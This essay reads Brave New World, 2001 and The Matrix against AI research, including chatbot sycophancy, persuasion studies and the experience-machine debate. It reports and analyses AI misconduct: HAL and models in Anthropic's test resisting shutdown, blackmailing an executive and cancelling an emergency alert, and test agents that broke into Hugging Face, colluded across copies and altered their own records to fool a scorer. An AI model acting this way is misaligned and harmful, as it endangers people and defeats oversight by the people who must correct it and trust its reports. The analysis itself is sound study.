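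Kass reads the same book as a warning about what people will choose when nobody forces them. In *Preventing a Brave New World* (2001), published just before he became chairman of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, he argued that Huxley's citizens have got rid of disease, war, grief and envy, as decent people want to do. But this has left them with shallow attachments and trivial pursuits, and they are too contented to notice. Kass thinks humane intentions can lead to Mond's London, so the absence of a dictator doesn't reassure him.

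Bostrom is right about the Epsilons, but the World State also improves people in ways that his allies would welcome. Its citizens don't fall ill, and they stay young until shortly before they die. Mond insists that the health and the stupidity have to come together, but his reasoning is circular. Kass needs better reasons, and the record since 1978 is mixed for him. The millions of children conceived through IVF seem as capable of love and grief as anyone else. But nobody could screen or edit an embryo until IVF had brought it out of the body, so people who said in 1971 that one step would lead to others were correct. They were wrong to think that no one could stop along the way, since Britain's fourteen-day rule has lasted for more than thirty years.

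Enhancement by free choice could produce something like castes without anyone planning them, if rich parents can buy an advantage and poor ones can't. The novel's bottles and castes don't illustrate this danger very well. Bostrom's reply to Mond doesn't help much with it, though subsidies might.

### Chatbots and soma

Kass also worries that people will weaken themselves because it is pleasant, which could happen without any change to embryos. Panagopoulos, in *Brave New World and the Scientific Dictatorship*, quotes a later lecture in which Huxley predicted that within a generation or so there would be a drug to make people "love their servitude", a phrase that recurs in his non-fiction. No such drug arrived, but people now compare soma with chatbots that are always available, always patient and usually on the user's side.

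The best-known experiment on this is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to help at first, but the benefit faded among heavy users.

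Most newspapers reported the trial's finding that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it and weren't randomly assigned a time, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off than four weeks without it.

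A larger trial came closer to Huxley's question. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied 3,532 people and adjusted, inside the model, how strongly it tried to form a relationship with each user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek such company in future. Wanting something more while liking it less is a familiar pattern in addiction. Extensive use brought no detectable benefit to users' psychological or social health.

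Soma doesn't follow this pattern, because it keeps working. Huxley's citizens feel wonderful every time they take it, and the objection to the drug is that they have nothing to complain about. If the chatbot findings hold up, the case against heavy chatbot use is the much more ordinary one that it doesn't make people happy. A critic could then make that case without having to prove, as John tried to, that there is something better than happiness.

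Soma also makes people easier to live with. Mond says that it calms their anger and reconciles them to their enemies. Flattering chatbots may do the reverse, and a Controller would have banned them as a threat to stability. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eleven models tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

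The comparison works better for how people react when someone takes the comfort away, as John did to the hospital workers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm and some described as a friend. After angry complaints, the company restored it for paying customers within days. The workers in Huxley's hospital were fighting for a ration that the State had designed to keep them quiet. OpenAI had no such plan, but it did have customers who were willing to pay to get the model back. A few months earlier it had withdrawn an update that made the same model too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Its staff could see what was wrong with flattery once they looked, but users' thumbs-up ratings had been rewarding it.

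## 2001: can a machine turn on its crew without malice?

In *2001*, HAL 9000 kills four of the five men on board *Discovery*, although nobody set out to make it a killer or ordered it to hurt anyone. OpenAI likewise never set out to make GPT-4o a flatterer. Arthur C. Clarke thought HAL's makers had given it conflicting instructions. If he was right, a machine can endanger people without malice, although many viewers remember HAL as a machine that turned evil.

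### What HAL does

The trouble starts when HAL, after admiring Bowman's sketches, asks whether he has any doubts about the mission. It mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, and the odd fact that the three sleeping crewmen trained separately and came aboard already in hibernation. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling a psychological report on the crew, and HAL says it is. Seconds later, it announces that a part in the antenna that keeps the ship in contact with Earth will fail within 72 hours.

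Bowman brings the part inside, and neither he nor Poole can find anything wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that its own 9000 computer, HAL's twin, thinks HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The two men shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, but HAL reads their lips through the window. They agree to disconnect HAL's higher functions if the part turns out to be sound. Bowman points out that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000 computer, and he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

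When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL attacks him with his own pod, and he tumbles away without air. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him and leaves his helmet behind. While he is gone, HAL switches off the hibernating crew's life support. It then refuses to open the doors for Bowman, explains that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and says goodbye. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock. As he removes HAL's modules one by one, HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better and says that it is afraid. It sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until it stops.

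HAL doesn't insult anyone or gloat. BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (2026) contrasts it with Ash, the android in *Alien*, who has explicit orders to sacrifice the crew if necessary. HAL has no such orders and works out for itself that the men are in the way.

Clarke and Kubrick gradually developed the idea of a machine that turns on its crew without malice. In their earliest draft the computer, then called Socrates, refuses to turn off the oxygen to two sleeping men during a demonstration, and cites Asimov's rule against harming people. In a later draft the computer, now called Athena, already puts the crew in danger through its obedience. It won't let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna, because a directive forbids leaving the ship unattended.

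### Kubrick's explanation and Clarke's

The finished film supports several explanations. HAL may have made a mistake about the antenna and then killed to avoid disconnection. Kubrick favoured something like this, telling Joseph Gelmis in an interview that HAL had an emotional crisis because it couldn't accept evidence that it was fallible. HAL's chess game against Poole adds a little support, since HAL misdescribes a move and neither of them notices.

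Clarke's novel instead attributes HAL's behaviour to a conflict between its duties. HAL is supposed to report accurately, but its orders for this flight require it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. The planners feared that the two men would accidentally reveal it in their broadcasts to Earth. The hibernating crew members already know the purpose because they will carry out the investigation, and they can't reveal it while they are asleep. HAL doesn't fully understand its own behaviour. It reports a fault in the radio link that lets Earth monitor its performance, without admitting to itself that it wants to break the link. Clarke wrote that HAL would remove the source of its frustrations "without rancour" and without pity.

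Clarke gave the same explanation in the 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and traces the killings to the order to conceal the mission's purpose from the crew. In the 1984 film adaptation, Chandra complains that HAL received its orders from "people who find it easy to lie".

This explanation appears in an early screenplay, so Clarke didn't invent it years later as an excuse. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Mission Control concludes that HAL's truth programming and its instructions to lie had produced an "incompatible conflict". Kubrick left the explanation out of the film but kept the scene that best supports it, in which HAL reports the fault just after trying and failing to get Bowman to talk about the secret.

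The planners faced an old moral question. People have long known that it is risky to send men into danger without telling them why, but the planners chose secrecy anyway and left HAL to carry it out.

### How the killings follow from the orders

On Clarke's account, HAL has roughly three instructions:

1. Give the crew accurate information and hide nothing from them.
2. Keep the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole until the ship arrives.
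3. Complete the mission, alone if the crew can't.

HAL can't follow both of its first two instructions while either man is awake and curious. If both men die, it can easily follow both, because there is nobody left to inform or deceive. Logicians call this vacuous truth: a statement about every member of a group is true if the group has no members. The third instruction gives HAL a reason to resist disconnection, since it can't complete the mission while switched off.

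HAL could do all this without hating the crew, but not if it had been instructed to put the men's lives first. Perhaps the planners thought that instruction too obvious to write down. Rojas cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued that a catastrophe needs only a very capable machine and people who can't state their preferences completely and correctly. In Rojas's example, a passenger asks a machine to get him to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver would know not to drive through a playground. Rojas says HAL's case is slightly different because its instructions are clear enough but can't all be obeyed.

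Yet the conflict doesn't explain everything. HAL could have told the men that it wasn't free to discuss the purpose of the mission, as personnel managers often do when they know about upcoming redundancies. That isn't full openness, but it is much closer to it than killing the crew. HAL could also have asked Mission Control to release it from the secret. The sleepers are another problem for Clarke's explanation. In the novel they already know what HAL is hiding, so killing them doesn't resolve the conflict. HAL has a reason to kill them only because they would disconnect it once they woke up and learned about Poole.

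The conflict therefore explains HAL's strange behaviour about the antenna, and the threat of disconnection explains most of the killing. Clarke's novel includes both. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know that one can wake up again, and it regards disconnection as death.

### The scientists behind HAL

Kubrick and Clarke took unusual care over the science. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, they consulted people at NASA, in universities and in industry on details as small as the grip shoes that keep a flight attendant on the floor. Their two advisers on HAL were Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory and visited the set, and I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War.

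Good had published a paper in 1965 on what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so he expected the intelligence explosion that Ted Chiang now doubts. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought then that human survival depended on building one soon, but in 1998 he wrote that "survival" should probably have been "extinction".

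In the novel, Clarke has the two advisers, Minsky and Good, discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains through a learning process that left nobody able to know exactly how a particular brain worked. This describes well how companies now make language models, though Clarke's date was about thirty years early. It is also a better guide to the danger than the film's rack of labelled modules. If the makers can't read a machine's aims from its design, they have to infer them from its behaviour, as Bowman and Poole try to do in the pod.

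In the novel, HAL became operational in 1997, and Stork marked that year with *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays by specialists. Stork, who worked on machine perception, wanted to know where the film's makers had been optimistic or pessimistic, and whether anyone could build a HAL. Yee (1997), reviewing the book, thought that Clarke and Kubrick's mistakes about AI mostly repeated the field's own. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

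The answers look different now.

| HAL's ability | Real machines in 1997 | Real machines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | A free program on a phone can beat any human |
| Speech | Dictation software had to learn each user's voice, and synthetic voices sounded flat | Chatbots hold fluent spoken conversations |
| Vision | Programs could match faces in good conditions but couldn't discuss a drawing | General-purpose models describe and criticise photographs and sketches |
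| Planning | Programs planned well in narrow fields with fixed rules | AI agents pursue loosely defined projects for days, with many mistakes |

Even lip-reading, which seemed far-fetched in 1968, is now partly possible for machines. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind tested a program on silent clips from BBC broadcasts. It got nearly half the words right, while a professional lip-reader got about an eighth. HAL reads lips more accurately than the program did, and does so from the side and through a window.

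A reviewer for Metroactive complained that some contributors to *HAL's Legacy* had little to say about how their work related to the film. They had little to say partly because the book was mostly about measuring abilities, while the film is about conduct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was an exception, since he asked in his chapter who is to blame when HAL kills. But in 1997 nobody could test how a machine with HAL's abilities would behave under HAL's pressures.

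### The executive and the blackmail message

In 2025 Anthropic ran something close to that test, placing language models in a simulated company with control of an email account. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. The model reads company emails showing that an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can then threaten to tell his wife.

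According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic tested sixteen models in all and varied the scene to find out what was causing the behaviour. Either facing replacement or disagreeing with the company about goals was enough on its own to lead some models to blackmail, and HAL is under both pressures. When the models faced neither, blackmail almost disappeared.

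A more extreme scenario in the same study was even closer to *2001*. The executive lay in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time.

Critics objected that the experiment was contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The researchers had put the affair and the shutdown in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to protect itself. Anthropic said it had never seen such blackmail in real use. The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model in an ordinary office would blackmail somebody. The experiment is like a crash test, which shows what happens to passengers in a collision but not how often cars collide.

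A related objection is that the models could tell they were in a test and played along. Anthropic checked this by sorting Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs where it had written that the scene was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it had written that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if it had been blackmailing people only for show. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

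Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in the training. Almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. When it had an email account and could act, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, some of it probably from science fiction.

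Kutasov and colleagues first tried to correct the behaviour by training a model on thousands of examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three scenes, fell only from 22 per cent to 15. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent. HAL's planners gave it orders without reasons. If they had explained the purpose of the secrecy, HAL would at least have had reasons to weigh.

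The Next Web reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but that result alone doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenes like the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations that looked different.

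### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

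OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records for six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the notes that a model writes to itself before it acts.

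Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But according to their notes, they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

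The agents broke into a company to get around a check they wrongly believed the scorer made. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have handed in their flags and passed.

The evidence about motive is good but has limits. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. Scorer information seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort it. Copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed its questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators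 wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing it.

The agents also knew they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. A third kept using its stolen access but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great. Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in.

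Clarke would have recognised the cause, which was a conflict between instructions. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so an agent given one of these couldn't both succeed and keep to the permitted method. Like HAL, it could have honestly reported that the task was impossible. Rojas notes OpenAI's own finding that some agents did give up, while others that put more effort into reasoning tried increasingly risky things. A reader commenting on an investigator's post from the AI blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish the task. This fits most of what the agents wrote, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests a grudge against Hugging Face.

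People at OpenAI had some warning. In late June an agent had gained control of the internal system that agents later used to message each other, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents brought it down. OpenAI paused some of its tests, installed a clean copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving each other messages again.

Other cases followed or came to light. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that agents under test had entered Indian organisations' systems and read confidential records. The organisations learned of it only because the AI companies reported it. The same article counts at least four cases in 2026 in which Anthropic's models hacked outside systems, and mentions OpenAI's apology for an agent that hacked an Australian government website. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents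 target Indian systems* reports that agents from Meta and Google also escaped their tests. It quotes Sandeep Shukla, a professor in Hyderabad, who thinks the real lesson is that organisations had failed to protect themselves. He may be right about the Indian firms, but the agents still entered systems they shouldn't have, however poorly protected those systems were.

In November, WorkOS, a developer software company, confirmed that an independent researcher's agent had escaped a test and copied some of the company's customer data. The agent was running on ARTEX, a free hacking tool. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that criminals and state-backed spies had been deliberately using the same tool in attacks for months. In those attacks, the malice came entirely from the people using the software, which did roughly what they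 wanted.

### HAL beside the real agents

HAL resembles real AI systems in some respects, most of all in the conflict between its instructions, but also in its calm voice. Kubrick first cast Martin Balsam as HAL but thought he sounded too colloquially American, and replaced him with the blander-voiced Douglas Rain. HAL is equally courteous when it wins at chess and when it leaves Bowman outside to die, so the crew can't judge its intentions from its manner. Chatbot users have the same difficulty, because developers train chatbots to sound helpful whether or not their answers are true. The Hugging Face agents' private notes were less calm in tone, and one agent responded to the message board with "OH MY GOD!"

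The agents' concealment only partly resembles HAL's. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it, though only in small trials. In every case that the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not a person. They made little effort to hide their reasoning, so the investigators could read it. HAL hides its plans much better, and it first learned to conceal things because people told it to.

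The film is a poorer guide to how many machines there might be. *Discovery* has one computer, and Bowman can end the danger by removing its modules. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, which divided the work and followed one another's instructions. When many of them stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, some others carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. In the film, HAL's twin on Earth has the same design but still reports HAL's mistake, which is optimistic. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single model, and most of them helped one another. That is worrying for anyone who plans to use one copy of a model to check another.

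The crew's reason for trusting HAL is also dated. They trust it because no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake, but nobody believes that about a language model. The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol overlooking a large amount of data and, on another occasion, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They kept using it because they didn't have time to read everything themselves. People may come to depend on unreliable machines without ever trusting them as Bowman trusted HAL.

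The film is most misleading about the fear of death. HAL pleads for its life, and audiences feel sorry for it. But a machine could resist disconnection without fear, because it can't finish its work once it is off. Omar Flórez, who leads the technical work on a Latin American language model, says in El Comercio's *Cuando la IA hace lo que le da la gana* that models in the blackmail test may be carrying out strategies to reach their goals, and that their blackmail doesn't show they feel fear.

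The Hugging Face agents are evidence for his view, because many of them did the opposite of what HAL does. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own attempts if the results might help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". The volunteer decided to run the test, noting that its own task was probably lost already and that the team had asked for the test.

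## The Matrix: would machines rule people, and would a pleasant illusion harm them?

Bowman stops HAL by pulling out its modules. In *The Matrix*, people try to stop the machines by blackening the sky to cut off their sunlight, but they still lose the war. The film makes two claims, that machines would rule people and that a comfortable illusion would harm the people inside it. Either could be true without the other, because machines could rule people without deceiving them, and a government or company could run the illusion instead of machines.

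### Six watts

Morpheus holds up a battery to show Neo what the machines want people for. The sum is short. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about ten million joules and gives nearly all of it off as heat, at a rate of about 116 watts. An engine can turn only part of that heat into useful work. Even for an ideal engine, the limit depends on the temperatures of the body and its surroundings, measured from absolute zero:

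Largest possible share = 1 − (surroundings / body) = 1 − (293 / 310) = 0.055

From a body at 37°C in a room at 20°C, the machines would get about 6 watts per person, enough for a small LED bulb. If the sunless world outside had cooled to freezing point, they would get about 14 watts. An ordinary engine that burned each person's food instead, and turned a third of its energy into work, would supply about 39 watts.

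Morpheus's details make the idea of people as a power source even less plausible. He says the body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat but doesn't say over what period. If he means a day, each motionless person in a pod needs about 6,300 kilocalories a day, roughly what a Tour de France cyclist eats per day during the race. He also says that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. A man's body contains something like 125,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for about seven weeks, so feeding someone for fifty years would take about 350 corpses.

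Morpheus adds that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". But a single large power station produces as much as 160 million people would at 6 watts each, so machines with fusion could do without the people. In Neil Gaiman's story "Goliath", written to promote the film, the machines use human brains as computer parts instead. This avoids the energy problem, though living in the simulation may leave those brains little spare capacity.

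The failure of the battery idea makes the film's future less likely, but the alternative could be worse for people. The machines in the film keep billions of people alive because people are useful to them. Machines that defeated people and had no use for them would have no reason to feed them. Today's AI systems depend on people to make the chips, run the power stations and write the text that developers use for training. This gives people some control, but they would lose much of it if machines took over those jobs.

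### Ruling people through what they see

The people in the pods cause no trouble because the machines supply everything they see, and the agents use force mainly on the few who notice that something is wrong. This warning doesn't depend on the film's premise that machines use people as batteries, since anyone who wants votes, money or quiet from people might rather shape what they see than threaten them.

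The best recent evidence on whether AI could help with this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Paid volunteers rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

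The AI seems to have persuaded more people because it wrote more. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Volunteers' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong.

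A person who can't tell true claims from false ones is in something like Neo's position, but the volunteers could leave and hear other views. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new donation. In the film, the machines' influence doesn't fade this way, because people in the pods hear nothing else. A closer comparison would be someone who gets news, advice and company from one chatbot every day, but the study doesn't show whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

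The AI systems also argued for whatever the researchers told them to. The experiments therefore show that AI could help someone rule by persuasion, but they don't show that an AI would try to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models argue for. The people running such a company would have a little of the power that the machines have in the film.

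### Who started the war

Morpheus doesn't know whether people or machines struck first. In *The Second Renaissance*, a two-part cartoon in the 2003 collection *The Animatrix*, people do. A household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The court treats it as property, and governments order the destruction of its kind. The surviving machines found a country, which makes such good products that human economies suffer. The country asks to join the United Nations, but the members refuse, blockade it and then bomb it.

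The machines do wrong too. They experiment on their prisoners, and their envoy blows up the assembly that has just signed the surrender. But people have several chances to avoid the war and turn down each one. Some people march for the machines' rights before the war, and the police attack them, so this isn't simply a case of ethics arriving late. The robot's name spells "Bigger", after Bigger Thomas, the young Black man on trial for murder in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. The cartoon therefore belongs partly with *R.U.R.* and the other stories in which machines stand for mistreated people.

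The trial matters as a warning about real AI only if an AI system could have something to lose. What makers owe to the minds they make also depends on that. The trade war is relevant even if machines feel nothing, since a government could bomb a rival's automated factories simply because its own firms couldn't compete with them.

### Cypher and the experience machine

Cypher has spent nine years outside the simulation, mostly eating gruel on a cold hovercraft. Over a simulated steak with Agent Smith, he asks to go back as someone rich and important. Viewers tend to despise him, but he also kills his friends to get his wish, so their dislike doesn't show whether they object to choosing a pleasant illusion.

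In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a pleasant illusion without the murders. A machine could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He asked whether they should plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and it is hard to say whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. If he was right, hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, is false.

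Life in the Matrix is much less tempting than life in Nozick's tank. Most of its inhabitants get an ordinary life in 1999, with commuting and dull jobs, because people rejected the version without suffering. Mustapha Mond's Londoners, by contrast, happily accept a life with very little suffering. Both outcomes are invented, so neither is evidence of what real people would accept.

Nozick's machine is also lonelier than the Matrix, because the friends a person makes in it don't exist, whereas friends made in the Matrix are usually real people in other pods.

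### Do people want reality, or just dislike change?

For decades philosophers treated the expected refusal as close to a refutation of hedonism. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation, that people prefer the life they already have. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. De Brigard told students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that even in the Monaco group, only half chose to leave.

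Dan Weijers objected that De Brigard had reversed the bias without removing it, since the machine was now the familiar life. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year students several versions of the choice. In the most neutral version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has been much happier in the machine. The students were asked which life would be better for him from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made Boris equally happy in both.

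| The choice | Who asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay out | Weijers | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave it for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave it for wealth in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who is happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
| Advise Boris, who is equally happy in both | Rowland | 90% |

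De Brigard's figures are rough because each group had only 24 students. The results for the unknown life and for Monaco differ by just one student, and chance alone could shift either result by about 20 percentage points. He still holds his view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds the example of people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The results don't support the idea that people care only about what is familiar. If they did, about as many should refuse to leave the machine as refuse to enter it, but 84 per cent refused to enter and only 46 per cent refused to leave for an unknown life. This comparison is imprecise because different students answered different questions. Weijers's own stages also suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. According to his later conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), support for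 the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the neutral one, and removing the bias towards the familiar accounted for only 12 points. Another 12 came from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and the other 16 from removing distractions such as doubts about whether the machine would work.

Rowland offers the most natural explanation, that people value reality but will give it up for enough happiness. That fits both the few students who left for prison and the many people who chose reality for Boris when he would lose no happiness by it. Rowland's result can't show how much people value reality, because even a slight preference would decide between two equally happy lives. These surveys also don't settle whether hedonism is true, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. Training in philosophy may not help much, as *The experience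 machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the idea that professional philosophers are immune to biases in these judgments.

People who say they value reality may also mostly value being with other people. In his 2018 talk, Weijers reported that 58 per cent of 140 Americans would turn down a machine of their own. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered separate machines, only 32 per cent would. In *The Matrix*, people lose their families by leaving the simulation. Neo has hardly any ties to lose, but a father of three who took the red pill would wake up on the hovercraft without his children.

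### Whether the steak is real

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks Cypher underrates the simulation. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, he argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation is not massively deceived. In his view, a table in the Matrix is a real table made of bits in a computer. Physicists found that solid tables are mostly empty space, and nobody concluded that there were no tables. Someone who grows up in the Matrix learns the word "table" from digital tables, so he is right when he says there is a table in the kitchen.

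Cypher also grew up inside the Matrix and has eaten only gruel since leaving, so every steak he ever ate was digital. On this view, he is wrong to say that his steak doesn't exist. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers adds that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke deny that simulated objects would be real, and Chalmers (2024) replies to them in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

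Even if Chalmers is right that the tables in the Matrix are real, Neo has other beliefs that are plainly false. He thinks that it is 1999, not around 2199, and that human beings run the government. The machines need him to believe these things because he might rebel if he knew the truth. The worst harm in the Matrix therefore comes from deception and captivity, and would remain even if everything in it were physically real. A simulation would be more like a foreign country than a prison if its inhabitants knew what it was and could leave whenever they liked. The sequels move towards this view. The program that designed the Matrix says that nearly everyone accepts it if they have a choice, even one they are barely aware of, and at the end of the original trilogy it promises to free those who want to leave.

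The rebels don't respect choice much more than the machines do. Morpheus warns Neo that there is no turning back once he takes the red pill, but he doesn't mention the war. When Neo and Trinity rescue Morpheus, they shoot a lobby full of guards, who are also prisoners in pods and have no idea what they are guarding.

### Baudrillard's complaint

Early in the film, Neo takes some computer discs from a hollowed-out copy of *Simulacra and Simulation*, by the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. Merrin, in *The horizon of a programmed reality*, notes that the script specified the book, that the Wachowskis gave copies to the lead actors, and that some of the dialogue comes from it. In a 2003 interview with the journalist Aude Lancelin, published in English as Lancelin (2004), Baudrillard said that the film had confused his new problem with Plato's old one, and called this "a serious flaw".

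In Plato's story, prisoners in a cave take shadows on the wall for the world, and one of them gets out and sees the sun. Neo does much the same. Baudrillard thought that in modern life the copies had replaced the original, so there was nowhere outside to escape to. Suppose a fishing village becomes famous through a television series and repaints its harbour to match the set. A visitor looking for the real village will find people living in the copy. Baudrillard called The Matrix a "film about the matrix that the matrix would have been able to produce". He complained that its characters are either in the Matrix or completely outside it, and thought it would have been more interesting to show the two colliding.

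Baudrillard's version is closer to how people meet AI now, because they have no separate real world to wake up in. A person reads a page written partly by people and partly by machines, some of it false, and has to act on it in the same world. But he goes too far if he means that we have nothing outside the copies to check them against. The persuasion researchers used an automated system that searched the web to check the claims in their volunteers' conversations. They found that some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Web searches can be wrong, but whether a claim about hospital waiting times is true doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

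### Copies, skills and the One

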